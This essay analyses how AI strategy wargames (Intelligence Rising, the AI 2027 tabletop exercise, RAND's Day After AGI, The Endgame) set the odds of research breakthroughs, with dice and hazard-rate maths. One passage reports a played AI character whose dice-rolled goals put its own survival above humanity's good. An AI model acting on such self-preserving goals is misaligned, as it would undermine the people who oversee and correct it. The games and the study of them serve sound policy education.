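# Setting the odds of research success in AI strategy games

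## What is a research roll, and what would make its odds right?

AI strategy games are tabletop or online exercises in which people play governments and technology companies over several simulated years of AI development. Players commit researchers, money or computing power to developing better AI, and every game needs a way to determine whether they succeed. One way is a research roll, a random draw that decides whether a player's investment yields a capability gain that turn, with odds that someone has to choose.

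Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of a role-play exercise held at Oxford in 2017, offers a simple example of a research roll. Two people play the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet, Google's parent company. They assign three units of talent, the game's token for AI researchers, to a general language model. Each unit lets them roll one six-sided die, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success, according to the designers' guide for newcomers, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. Suppose that one success is enough. If the dice show 2, 4 and 5, the company gains a capability level, one step on the game's scale of AI ability. It can then choose options such as a text-completion product that adds to its budget or an automated propaganda tool that adds to its soft power. If the 5 had been a 4, the research would have produced nothing that turn, while the team playing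 Tencent, the Chinese technology company, rolled for the same advance.

A designer chose 5 as the lowest winning number. If it were 4, research would go faster, and the players would race and bargain on a different timetable.

### Who plays, and what a turn stands for

The players are seldom hobbyists. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Seven were for think tanks and NGOs, seven for university courses, four for AI companies and two for insurers. Most of the rest were for student groups, training courses and conferences. In at least ten games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance.

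In the game *Intelligence Rising*, a session takes about four hours and each round stands for two years, according to the account of the same name by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute where Shahar Avin conceived the game. Players often cover ten to fourteen years, which gives a company only five to seven rounds in which to roll. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, describes an exercise from his Long Game Project that has six turns of only one month each. It is about the AI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

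The *War Gamers' Handbook*, the U.S. Naval War College's guide for its own game designers, calls this way of keeping time "move-step." Every move covers a predetermined period, and the designer may skip stretches in which nothing of interest happens. The alternative is running time, where, for instance, thirty minutes on the wall clock equal one day in the game. The length of a move matters for research rolls because a one-in-three chance of success can't be interpreted without knowing how much time the move covers.

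### Four terms

The success probability per turn is the chance that a given investment gains the level in one turn. A single researcher rolls one die and succeeds on a 5 or a 6, so the success probability is one in three.

The waiting time is the number of turns until the level arrives. With a one-in-three chance each turn, it averages three turns. That average is a poor guide for planning, though, because a third of players would have the level after one turn and about 30 per cent would still not have it after three.

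The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a turn stands for two years, a one-in-three roll is a hazard of about 18 per cent a year. In a game with one-month turns, the same roll gives a company a chance of more than 99 per cent of having its breakthrough within a year. A designer who copies a dice rule from a game with a different turn length therefore changes what the rule implies about AI. With a plain die, the hazard stays the same however long the company has been trying, so a team that has failed four times is no more likely to succeed on its next roll than one that has just begun. Some designers prefer a progress track, where successes or points add up over turns until the player reaches the level, so the hazard climbs as the track fills.

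Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a referee gives each of a hundred projects a 30 per cent chance and about thirty succeed, the referee is well calibrated; if sixty succeed, the odds were much too low. One project is not enough to judge calibration. Results within the game are not enough either, because a fair die will produce about 30 per cent successes whether or not that is a sensible figure for AI research. Testing calibration requires comparing the game's odds with what happens outside it.

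### Rule, referee or both

AI strategy games descend from military wargaming, where deciding the result of a player's action is called adjudication. The Naval War College uses chess as an example of rigid adjudication, because strict rules fix the result of every move, and an art show as an example of free adjudication, because the judges rely on their own professional judgment. Semirigid adjudication combines the two. In the version Epstein takes from the college, the rules produce a result, which the lead adjudicator may then modify or overrule.

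Umpires of Kriegsspiel, the Prussian war game, settled moves with tables and dice in the 1820s. By the 1870s many had switched to judgement because, as Epstein recounts, the rules were too slow for real operations. Turnitsa (2016) compares these methods in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*. A fixed system is quick and needs no referee, but it cannot handle situations its designer did not foresee. Referees can, but they need much time and labour and bring their own opinions and biases. Combining the two gives referees data to draw on but slows them down further, because they have to enter information into the system as well as make judgements.

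The rulebook, a person, or both can set the odds of a research roll. A rulebook can give everybody the same odds, as with the roll of 5 or 6 in the opening example. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early, unstructured form of Intelligence Rising in which the facilitator determined the outcomes, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. In one version that Epstein tried, the player states the odds of an action, the rulebook turns them into a target on a 20-sided die, and a judge (an AI model in this case) may adjust the target before the roll.

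A single game can also combine methods. The later version of Intelligence Rising uses a dice rule for research, but the facilitator still uses judgement for players' free-form policy moves, such as nationalising a company. According to CSER, moving towards written rules made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needs.

None of this requires dice. Turnitsa separates the question of who decides from the question of how much chance to allow. In his example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a 0.25 chance of hitting, and the designer can simply rule that 25 hit. Wargamers call this the expected-value method. An equivalent rule for research would be that three researchers always produce exactly one success, and players could then work out in the first round what year each company would finish. Turnitsa adds chance because no model covers every variable in real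 operations, and the decision-maker could not account for all of them either. If that is the die's purpose, a research roll should involve more luck the more its rule leaves out.

### Four things that "the right odds" can mean

Someone who knows the field could judge a one-in-three research roll to be wrong for any of four largely unrelated reasons.

The average pace may be off. With two-year turns, a single researcher with a one-in-three chance of success per turn gains a level every six years on average. An expert who expects such a step every two years will want far better odds. Designers probably hear this complaint most often, because anyone with a view on AI timelines can make it.

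The odds can also be right at the usual budget but wrong about the reward for spending more. Under the dice rule, a second researcher raises the chance of success from 33 to 56 per cent. Someone could accept the 33 per cent but think a second researcher would add only a few points, because the two would queue for the same computers. Players constantly use the gain from an extra researcher to make decisions, such as judging how much it is worth to poach one from a rival, or how much they would give up by signing a treaty that halves everyone's research.

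A research roll also makes the wait vary from game to game. If the die were replaced with a progress track that gains one point a turn and needs three, the level would arrive on turn three in every game. The average wait would still be three turns, but there would be no run-to-run variance, which is how much results differ between plays in which the players make the same choices. The die produces a good deal of it, so an expert could accept the average wait for both and still think one of them absurd.

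Last, a game may or may not link rivals' luck. Suppose two companies each have a one-in-three chance of success per turn. If each rolls its own die, both succeed in one turn out of nine, and exactly one succeeds and pulls ahead in four out of nine. If they share a single roll, each company's odds stay the same, but they succeed together a third of the time and neither ever gains a lead. Designers can treat a published method that every laboratory picks up as a shared shock, which moves all developers together, and one company's failed training run as a private shock, which moves only that company. The mix of the two strongly affects whether the game has front-runners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among their recurring storylines that teams often reach the most advanced AI simultaneously. How much that suggests about the real race depends partly on how closely the rules linked the teams'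 luck.

### Teaching and analysis

How much these errors matter depends on what the game is for. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* divides wargames into learning games, in which players learn through their own decisions, and analytic games, in which other people learn from the players' decisions. It adds that most games contain some of both.

Intelligence Rising belongs mainly with the learning games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes". They say they deliberately made AI progress in the first official version faster than their own median estimates, so that players would think AI might move faster than they had expected. They also wanted a short timeline to keep the political world recognisable. Avin and colleagues had already explained that nobody can realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, that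 role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, and that a quick game is more dramatic. They say they point out the bias in every debrief.

This trade-off seems fair as long as players are told about the distortion and can discount it. A classroom game that misstates how much spending improves the odds is harder to excuse. A laboratory head who plays a game in which three extra researchers nearly guarantee a breakthrough may come away believing that hiring wins races, and a debrief about timelines would not correct that.

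Games meant to inform policy must meet a stricter standard. In its *Wargaming Handbook*, CICDE, the French armed forces' centre for joint concepts and doctrine, pairs analytical games with rigid rules, generally algorithms, and the most realistic data possible. NATO's wargamers agree that rules need an analytic basis, and they caution designers against borrowing combat tables from hobby games without checking the sources. But they think that even with good tables, a wargame alone does not predict, and that its main use is to study why players decide as they do. So the designer of an analytical game need not prove that its odds are true, but should be able to explain to a policy adviser where each number came from and defend that explanation under further questioning.

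The right odds are hardest to identify where they would be most useful. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013) argues that the usual methods break down on novel problems for which we have little experience or data, and when the aim is to explore a situation instead of teaching a familiar one. Its examples are information warfare and regional nuclear conflict. Advanced AI fits the description at least as well.

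The two purposes also overlap in practice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw recommendations for governments and companies from their 43 games, but some of their findings depend more than others on how fast research moves in the game. They found, for example, that government policy tended to be slow and reactive. Real governments may well behave like that, but a deliberately fast pace would also push players towards slow, reactive policy, because each government gets fewer turns between one capability level and the next. Their finding that players usually split into blocs along national lines probably depends much less on the dice.

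## How do existing AI games turn investment into odds?

Intelligence Rising is unusual among AI games in tying the chance of a breakthrough to the number of researchers a player commits. Other designers fix the pace of progress before play begins, let a referee decide what each project achieves, or start the game after the breakthrough. Few have published complete rules, so players' accounts of particular sessions are often the best evidence of how a game works.

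### Intelligence Rising before the dice

For its first two years, Intelligence Rising was unstructured. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, including starting AI projects. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The facilitator told teams their results privately or announced them to everyone in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world, which they tried to keep sound by following research on AI and AI strategy.

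Facilitators who used a random number generator had to choose a probability first, but those who just announced that a project had worked might never have thought about its odds. Avin and colleagues describe no rule for choosing between the two methods or for setting the probability. They did tell players that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has only a 10 per cent chance of doing, and they could have written a similar guideline for research results.

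In one of these games, held in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035 in the game, the *New York Times* had confirmed that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, and its sources were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that the system was safe. The facilitator had decided the technological progress that led there. A facilitator who expected AGI in 2060 would have given the players a different 2035, whatever they had spent on research. The organisers asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions in a debrief after the game, too late to change the outcome.

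### One die per unit of talent

The 2019 version introduced a written system for research. Eight players ran two governments and two companies, and a technology tree fixed the order in which advances could come. Every turn, each organisation had a limited amount of talent, which it could put into research on new technologies or into developing products and capabilities, publicly or in secret. This version also introduced the die for each unit of talent. Avin and colleagues say they made talent scarce because they wanted players to compete for an input to research and thought the friction would push them towards more creative solutions. Their description of the dice rule does not give the number a die has to show.

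The rule that a 5 or 6 succeeds comes from the designers' guide for newcomers, a set of player slides for Intelligence Rising. The slide with this rule applies it to "actions", and players assign their talent separately from the two actions they take each round. But that slide also lists new technologies and products among the possible results, so the threshold probably covers research too.

A team must assign all of its talent every turn, so it can't hold researchers back for later. But it can gain more by spending budget on recruitment or using soft power to attract them, and some advances also bring researchers. The card for a general language model gives its developer one more unit of talent, so that team rolls one more die next turn. Income from a product can pay for further hiring. One lucky early roll can therefore improve a team's odds for the rest of the game, even if the number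 needed on each die stays the same.

The slides do not give the price of a unit of talent, so nobody outside the game can work out the chance of a breakthrough for a given budget. They omit the number of successes a project needs. A company that assigns three units has about a 70 per cent chance of a breakthrough if it needs one success, 26 per cent if it needs two and under 4 per cent if it needs three. It is also undocumented whether successes carry over to the next turn and whether AGI is harder to reach than a language model. When asked for the full rules, the developers replied that many were still under development and known only to them.

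### What happened in one game

An online session of Intelligence Rising gives a hint about the missing number. The four teams had agreed to stop most research into more powerful AI, but Alphabet openly broke the agreement and pursued AGI. China responded with military and cyber attacks, and Alphabet lost most of its researchers. The game master let Alphabet roll for AGI with its one remaining unit of talent, and the roll failed.

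He probably wouldn't have made that roll if AGI had needed two new successes in a single turn, since one die can't produce them. Either one success was enough or Alphabet could add to successes from earlier turns. If one was enough, and the slides' winning numbers applied, the last researcher had a one-in-three chance. China's attack worked because it took away dice, so the rule gives players a good reason to attack a rival's researchers. Tying the odds to computing power would give them the same reason to bomb data centres.

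China then pursued what the game calls CAIS, for comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised AI systems that together can do what an AGI could. Its player chose to spend years checking the system before deploying it fully. A roll of a ten-sided die decided whether it was safe, and it was. The accounts of the game don't include the winning numbers. A ten-sided die lets a game master set the odds in steps of ten percentage points, which is convenient when estimating them on the spot. The years of checking may well have improved China's odds. Players on the American side expected the safety advances already made in the game to help Alphabet in the same way if it ever had to roll for a safe AGI.

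When the United States offered to submit to Chinese leadership, the game master judged that a populist American president made success very unlikely, and the roll failed. He later wrote that he should have rolled to see whether Alphabet could keep its project secret, but that the move had surprised him.

He also decided what happened to companies that nobody was playing. The American players believed the agreement would freeze progress, but learned at the end of the turn that firms such as OpenAI and Sony would carry on regardless. The speed of these unplayed companies is undocumented, though it affects the game as much as the winning number on a die, since it determines how long a treaty among the players can delay progress.

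The rule may also vary between games played under this name. According to CSER, the game has had five versions, including an online role-play game, a tabletop game and an educational board game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (March 2025) describes sessions that still used dice, with teams such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, but gives no numbers. Some enthusiasts have written their own variants, including one with no research roll. In that variant, five groups play five rounds of three years each, and the organisers write five to eight new scenarios every round based on what the players have done.

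### Progress on a schedule

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, runs a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans at it by the end of 2027. The exercise opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than the best humans and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point at which their forecast is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In *About Us*, they report more than 30 runs, most of which ended with somebody developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

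They don't explain on that page how research advances from then on, but Steven Adler, who took part, writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025) that AI abilities advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and Adler, who played the AI, became more capable every round. He rolled dice to determine his character's goals, not its progress. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to. In a later session, the AI player drew the character's goals from a range that included good ones, bad ones and mixtures.

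The organisers therefore leave to chance whether the first very powerful AI will share human values, which they think nobody can answer, and fix the pace of AI research, which they have spent years forecasting. This division is defensible and makes a four-hour session much easier to run. But they have said they are uncertain about the pace too, and *AI 2027* is their best guess at how much AI will speed up research. A die could represent the spread around that guess. With a fixed schedule, every group reaches superintelligence at about the same time unless the players do something drastic, and a group that plays only once may take the date for a fact.

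This exercise also differs from Intelligence Rising in using waiting times. The forecasters divided AI ability into levels and estimated how long each would take to follow the one before. The designers never have to convert these times into a success probability per turn, because nobody rolls dice. Neither the organisers nor Adler describes any way for a company to get an earlier breakthrough by investing more. The basis for the numbers is better documented than in the other games, though, since the forecast behind the exercise's pace is public and the team offers to pay people who find errors in it.

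A schedule stops working when players change the pace of AI development, which they often do. In one session the American president, who was much more worried about AI than a real one would probably be, led an international agreement to pause development. In another, missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. The facilitator then seems to decide how much a pause delays the next level, or how much progress is possible with a fraction of the chips, since the organisers have published no rule for this. That decision determines whether a pause looks worthwhile to the players who negotiated it.

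The team may eventually have to write such rules down. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for a developer, describes plans for an online version that might reach millions of players. Language models would play the other characters, so the game would not need a facilitator. One reader interested in the job asked for a description of the exercise because he had found "precious little mechanical information" in the published summary. The software will need either an explicit rule for how bombing a data centre affects research or a language model that improvises one.

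### Exercises that begin after the breakthrough

Some exercises don't need research odds because they begin after the research has succeeded. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs one such series, called Day After AGI. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. They receive a scenario in which a development in frontier AI has caused an acute crisis, and they recommend a US government response. The scenario's writers decide in advance what AI can do, who has it and when it arrived.

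Participants may well recommend spending on research. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* analysis of a scenario called Two Moonshots, those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity tended to favour holding back Chinese AI or speeding up American AI. But the exercise is about what to recommend, so nobody has to work out whether the extra money would have produced anything.

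In RAND's exercise, which had no research roll, the odds came from participants' own estimates of what AI progress would bring and how soon. RAND found that their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to respond to an AGI, which in turn depended on what they took an AGI to be. Those who believed that the first country to have one would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The exercise exposed these disagreements, which a research roll would have hidden by giving everyone the same odds. But a format like this can't show how officials behave after they have spent heavily on a project and got nothing, a situation that dice often produce.

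### Referees with no rule to follow

D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame goes furthest in the other direction, with no attempt to model resources. About 40 players represent AI companies, governments, investors and the public over three rounds, which take about an hour and a half in total. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley, explains that if the OpenAI team wants to release a new model, it can just declare that it has, and the game master decides whether to allow it. Players didn't know what the game master would allow, such as whether they could build chip factories in the Texas desert, or do that and something else in the same turn.

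This game doesn't model investment, so the odds can't depend on it. A laboratory that has saved up money and chips has the same odds as a poorer one, except to the extent that the game master remembers the difference. The preview's reviewer understood that Phoenix needed a game he could teach very quickly, but thought this choice made the game less useful as a simulation. The reviewer's own plan gives players five resources (fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital) and treats research as a gamble with diminishing returns. Each new model would earn its developer money but might also be dangerous. The plan has no numbers yet.

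Another participant, who had also played the AI Futures exercise, had the same complaint about both games. He wanted to trust that the simulation responded accurately to players' creative strategies, and felt that the game master's need to make quick decisions limited how accurately it could. He thought he learned about as much from The Endgame as from the exercise, which took him more than four times as long.

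Contrary Research has a game for five teams, set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, with a language model as game master. The teams negotiate and submit their decisions privately, then the model processes all the decisions at once and narrates what happens. The organisers say the game involves no dice or luck, and that results depend on the quality of a team's strategy and on how well it negotiates, deceives and anticipates the others.

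Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same five submissions to an AI game master could lead to a different story if the organisers ran the round again. The size of this variation is unknown, and players can't see a die roll. The model also decides how much a research investment achieves, possibly without ever forming a probability, and a team that describes its project persuasively could do better than one that has committed more to it. Players of Intelligence Rising can count dice before deciding what to assign, but players facing an AI game master can't judge their odds in a similar way unless the organisers tell the model to state them before it gives the result.

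In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, language models are the players too. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's chat model each run the company that made them, competing for computing power, capital and influence in one-year turns. A three-tier jury assesses their behaviour in both numbers and words, and updates the world after every turn. The developers describe the project as open source, so an outsider should be able to find out how the jury turns computing power into progress, which isn't possible with the facilitator of a tabletop exercise.

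### The designs compared

The table lists who set each number separately from the reason for it, because designers often explain only part of a rule. For instance, the designers of Intelligence Rising have explained why they use talent, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues have explained why they wanted a fast game, but the slides contain no argument for 5 or 6 as the winning numbers.

| Game | What players invest | What decides a gain | Who set the number | Published reason |
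|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, free-form | Any research project they propose | The facilitator, sometimes with a random number generator | The facilitator, during play | None for particular odds |
| Intelligence Rising, dice version | Talent | One die per unit; 5 or 6 succeeds. Successes needed: undocumented | The designers | For scarce talent and a fast overall pace; none in the slides for 5 or 6 |
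| AI Futures Project exercise | No research stake documented | The schedule in *AI 2027*; effect of pauses or lost chips undocumented | The scenario's forecasters | Yes, for the schedule |
| RAND's Day After AGI | Nothing; they recommend a policy | The scenario, before play | The scenario's writers | No research odds to explain |
| The Endgame | Nothing; they declare actions | The game master | The game master, if anyone | None documented |
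| Contrary Research's game | Decisions submitted each round | A language model | Nobody; the odds are implicit | None documented |
| *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* | Computing power and capital | A three-tier jury | Undocumented | Undocumented; described as open source |

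## What do the common dice rules imply about spending and waiting?

A designer who wants spending to change the odds, as it does in the dice version of Intelligence Rising, can choose among four common rules. Players can roll one die for every unit they invest, or roll once and add a bonus for spending. They can also invest a fixed amount and then roll with a chance of success that grows as they keep investing, or collect successes on a track until they have enough. A designer can tune any of these rules to give the same odds for a typical investment, but they will still differ in how much one more researcher helps, how long a team may have to wait, and how often a small laboratory beats a large one.

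### One die per researcher

Intelligence Rising's one die per researcher is a dice pool, a rule that counts each die above a set number as a success. Take its winning numbers, 5 and 6, and assume that one success is enough. A single die fails with a probability of 2/3. A team of n researchers gets nothing only if all n dice fail, which has a probability of (2/3)^n, so its success probability per turn is

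1 − (2/3)^n

The chance of at least one success in a turn is 33 per cent with one researcher, 56 with two, 70 with three and 80 with four. The second researcher adds 22 points, the third 15 and the fourth 10. The gains shrink even though the researchers don't hinder each other, because the team needs only one success and any further successes in the same turn are worth nothing.

The hazard rate gives a clearer picture of what each researcher contributes. The number 2/3 equals exp(−0.405), because 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 3/2, so the formula becomes

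1 − exp(−0.405n)

The chance that at least one of n researchers succeeds in a turn equals the chance that an event with a hazard rate of 0.405n per turn happens within one turn. The rate for one researcher is higher than the one-in-three chance of success because it allows for more than one success in a turn. Doubling the researchers doubles the hazard rate, however many there are already. Lowering the lowest winning number from 5 to 4 raises the rate per researcher from 0.405 to 0.693, so everybody's research goes about 70 per cent faster.

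Economists use the same mathematics to study patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed identical firms competing for a prize that goes to whichever innovates first. Each firm invests a sum x, which gives it a hazard rate h(x), and its chance of having succeeded by time t is 1 − exp(−h(x)t). Replacing h(x) with 0.405n and t with one turn gives the dice pool's formula. Loury allows returns to increase at first but assumes that they eventually diminish until more money adds almost nothing to the hazard rate, whereas in a dice pool the fortieth researcher adds as much to it as the first. A designer who uses a plain pool therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that AI research doesn't have diminishing returns, although only evidence can settle whether it does.

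Because the hazard is proportional to the number of researchers, six researchers working for one turn have the same chance of success as three working for two turns (91 per cent). Merging two laboratories' teams does not change their combined chance of making the breakthrough. Players do gain by spreading researchers over several projects, though. Four researchers on one project gain 0.8 levels a turn on average, while two on each of two projects gain 1.1 in total, because fewer successes are wasted. Unless one advance is urgent, a team that understands the odds will start as many projects as it can.

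Requiring two successes in the same turn reverses that advice. One researcher has no chance, two have an 11 per cent chance and four have 41 per cent. Doubling the team from two to four multiplies the hazard rate by more than four, so players should put everyone on one project and laboratories have a good reason to merge. The early stretch of increasing returns in Loury's model has a similar effect. The number of successes a project needs therefore determines whether the game favours big laboratories over small ones.

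The classic version of *Axis & Allies*, a board game about the Second World War, uses a dice pool for research. Players buy dice for five production certificates each and need to roll at least one 6. One die gives them a 17 per cent chance and four give them 52 per cent. They have to pay for all their dice and roll them together. A player with 30 certificates can buy six dice, for a 67 per cent chance. If she could buy and roll them one at a time and stop at the first 6, she would have the same chance but would spend only 20 certificates on average.

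### One roll with a bonus

Some designers prefer a single die with a bonus for spending. Suppose a team needs 5 or more on a six-sided die and adds 1 to the roll for each researcher after the first. Each extra researcher then adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of success, until a team of five can't fail. The table compares this rule with two versions of the dice pool.

| Researchers | Pool, one success needed | Pool, two successes needed in one turn | One die, +1 per extra researcher |
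|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 83% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% | 100% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% | 100% |

The single die and the one-success pool give similar odds for teams of up to four, and players might not notice the difference during a session. They differ most at the fifth researcher, who adds 7 percentage points in the pool and leaves a 13 per cent chance of failure, but removes all remaining risk with the single die. Players will give up a lot for certainty, so under the single-die rule a team of four has a strong reason to poach a researcher from a rival, and the rival has an equally strong reason to poach back. Nothing about AI research suggests that a fixed number of people can guarantee a breakthrough in a given year. A designer can avoid the problem by ruling that a 1 always fails, which caps the odds at 83 per cent.

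The designer can also build in diminishing returns by requiring more researchers for each further +1. If the bonus goes up by 1 every time the team doubles, then one, two, four and eight researchers have success chances of 33, 50, 67 and 83 per cent. Each doubling raises the hazard rate by roughly 60 to 70 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a dice pool. This takes one line in the rulebook, and is harder to do with a pool.

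*A World at War*, a strategy game about the Second World War, has elaborate rules for a single research roll. According to GMT Games' *Research & Diplomacy Tables* (2018), a result of 8 or more in general research is a breakthrough, after which research in that field starts again from nothing. A result of 1 has no effect, but results from 2 to 7 give bonuses from +1 to +6, which appear to help with the next attempt. A near miss is therefore worth more than a bad failure, and the rule works partly as a progress track. In several fields, every earlier success subtracts 1 from later rolls, so advances get harder. The tables also limit how fast players can put resources into jets, rockets and other high technology. A player may assign one research point in the first year of a project, two in the next, and so on. For jets and rockets, a low enough result cancels the project, which cannot happen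 with a plain dice pool.

### Paying first, rolling later

In the rules so far, a team can succeed on its first roll after paying for only one researcher. *Master of Orion*, a computer game about competing space empires, prevents this. According to the manual Barcia (1993) wrote for his own game, every device has a base cost in research points, and players have no chance of discovering the device until they have spent that amount. After that, the chance of a breakthrough rises by 1 percentage point for every further 2 per cent of the base cost they spend. If a device has a base cost of 100 points, a player who has spent 150 has a 25 per cent chance that turn.

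An empire that spends 10 points a year on such a device has no chance of a breakthrough for the first ten years. Its chance is then 5 per cent in the eleventh year, 10 per cent in the twelfth, 15 per cent in the thirteenth, and so on. The breakthrough comes after 15.3 years on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far results stray from the average) of only 2.6 years. Doubling the spending to 20 points a year cuts the average wait to 8.7 years, a little more than half. The faster programme also uses more points in total, about 173 against 153, because there are fewer yearly rolls while the points accumulate.

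These figures leave out a rule that further favours patience. Each year the game adds "interest" to a player's investment, equal to 15 per cent of the total so far or that year's spending, whichever is lower. Barcia says he wanted to encourage steady investment over crash funding. A player who stops paying gets no chance of a discovery that turn and loses 10 per cent of the investment every turn until work resumes.

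The rule also limits bad luck. By the manual's arithmetic, the chance reaches 100 per cent once a player has spent three times the base cost. In the sequel, according to StrategyWiki's *How research really works*, a player who has spent twice the base cost is certain to get the technology on the next turn. A dice pool never guarantees success. With a one-in-three chance per turn, about one in a hundred lone researchers would still be waiting after eleven turns.

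The software may not have followed the manual. In the forum thread *Got a question on MOO1*, one player estimated from their records that the chance rose by 1 percentage point for every 4 per cent of the base cost spent, half the rate in the manual. Another player recalled that spending three times the cost reliably produced a breakthrough, which fits the manual. Neither had tested the question systematically. Designers who borrow odds from a commercial game might do well to run the game and count how often research succeeds.

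For an AI game, this rule makes the strong assumption that a capability level has a minimum price and that the designer knows roughly what it is. But it helps players plan. If a treaty halves spending, everyone can calculate how long it delays the earliest possible breakthrough, whereas in a dice pool any team still working on the problem could succeed next turn.

### The wait and its spread

If research has the same probability p of succeeding each turn, the average wait is 1/p turns and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p. A lone researcher waits 3 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Four researchers wait 1.25 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

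Doubling a team from two to four doubles the hazard rate but cuts the average wait only from 1.8 turns to 1.25, because nobody can finish in less than one turn. Without turns, and with a constant hazard rate, the wait would fall by half. The shortfall is larger when turns are longer.

The game may also end before the research succeeds. A session of Intelligence Rising lasts four to six rounds, according to its player slides. If a lone researcher needs one success and works on the same project throughout, the project is still unfinished at the end of 20 per cent of four-round games and 9 per cent of six-round games.

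A progress track makes the wait more predictable. Suppose a team rolls once a turn and needs k successes, each with probability p. It waits k/p turns on average, with a standard deviation of √(k(1 − p))/p. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative spread:

√((1 − p)/k)

Needing k successes divides the relative spread of the wait by the square root of k. With one die a turn, the relative spread is 82 per cent for a team that needs one success, 41 per cent for a team that needs four, and 27 per cent for a team that needs nine. The average wait grows in proportion to k, but the standard deviation grows more slowly because lucky and unlucky steps partly cancel out.

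The track in that example also takes four or nine times as long, so it helps to hold the average fixed. Suppose a level should take six years on average. A single step with a constant hazard rate of one in six per year has a standard deviation of six years. Dividing the level into four such steps, each averaging a year and a half, reduces the standard deviation to three years. With one step, there is a 28 per cent chance that the level arrives within two years and a 14 per cent chance that it takes more than twelve. With four steps, these chances are 5 per cent and 4 per cent. A player told only that the level takes about six years would not know how much the time can vary.

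The square-root rule depends on the steps being independent. If the whole approach is flawed, or the problem is harder than anyone thought, all four steps will be slow and the errors won't cancel. A designer who splits a level into many small steps and rolls separately for each therefore risks making progress look more predictable than they believe it is. One remedy is to roll once at the start of the game to set the difficulty of the whole track.

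On a progress track, doubling the number of dice still doubles the average rate of successes. The track changes how much luck affects the wait, but it doesn't by itself introduce diminishing returns. A designer who wants diminishing returns has to add them separately, for instance by charging more for the third and fourth dice.

### Four researchers against two

Suppose that one laboratory assigns four researchers to a new capability level while a rival assigns two, and each needs one success. In any turn the larger laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the smaller 56 per cent. Their dice are independent, so there are four possible results:

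- both succeed, 45 per cent;
- only the larger succeeds, 36 per cent;
- only the smaller succeeds, 11 per cent;
- neither succeeds, 9 per cent.

If neither succeeds, they roll again with the same odds, so only the other three results affect who finishes first. Dividing the probability of each by the 91 per cent chance that at least one succeeds gives a 39 per cent chance that the larger laboratory finishes first, a 12 per cent chance that the smaller does, and a 49 per cent chance that they tie.

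Loury's model, which has no turns, gives a different result for the same two laboratories. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate, so the larger laboratory, with four of the six researchers, wins two-thirds of the time and the smaller wins one-third. Ties never happen in this model, but dividing time into turns makes almost half of all races end in draws.

Longer turns produce more ties. If the hazard rates stay the same but the designer replaces each two-year turn with eight quarterly turns, the larger laboratory is strictly first 63 per cent of the time, the smaller 30 per cent, and they tie only 7 per cent of the time. A game with two-year turns and good odds would produce plenty of the simultaneous arrivals that Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw in Intelligence Rising, even if the real race had none. A designer who wants to keep long turns can break ties with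 another roll, which the larger laboratory should win about 56 per cent of the time to restore the two-to-one odds.

The smaller laboratory does much worse on a progress track. If both teams keep the same dice and each needs three successes in total, the larger one finishes first 75 per cent of the time, the smaller 11 per cent, and they tie 14 per cent of the time. The smaller laboratory's chance of a clear win is almost the same as when one success is enough, but its chance of finishing no later than its rival falls from 61 to 25 per cent. A weaker team that needs only one success can reasonably hope to get lucky, but one that needs three has much more reason to negotiate a treaty, steal the rival's work or attack its data centres. Players who see this will behave differently, so a rule chosen for its effect on waiting times also affects the diplomacy.

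### What players do when a rival joins

So far the number of researchers has been fixed, but players choose how much to spend, and their choice depends on when they have to pay. Loury's firms pay once, at the start, and keep the hazard rate they have bought until the race ends. He found that each firm spends less as the number of competitors grows, although the first innovation still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept his hazard rates but added a running cost that firms pay until one succeeds, on top of a fixed cost at the start. Under these rules, each firm spends more as the number of competitors grows.

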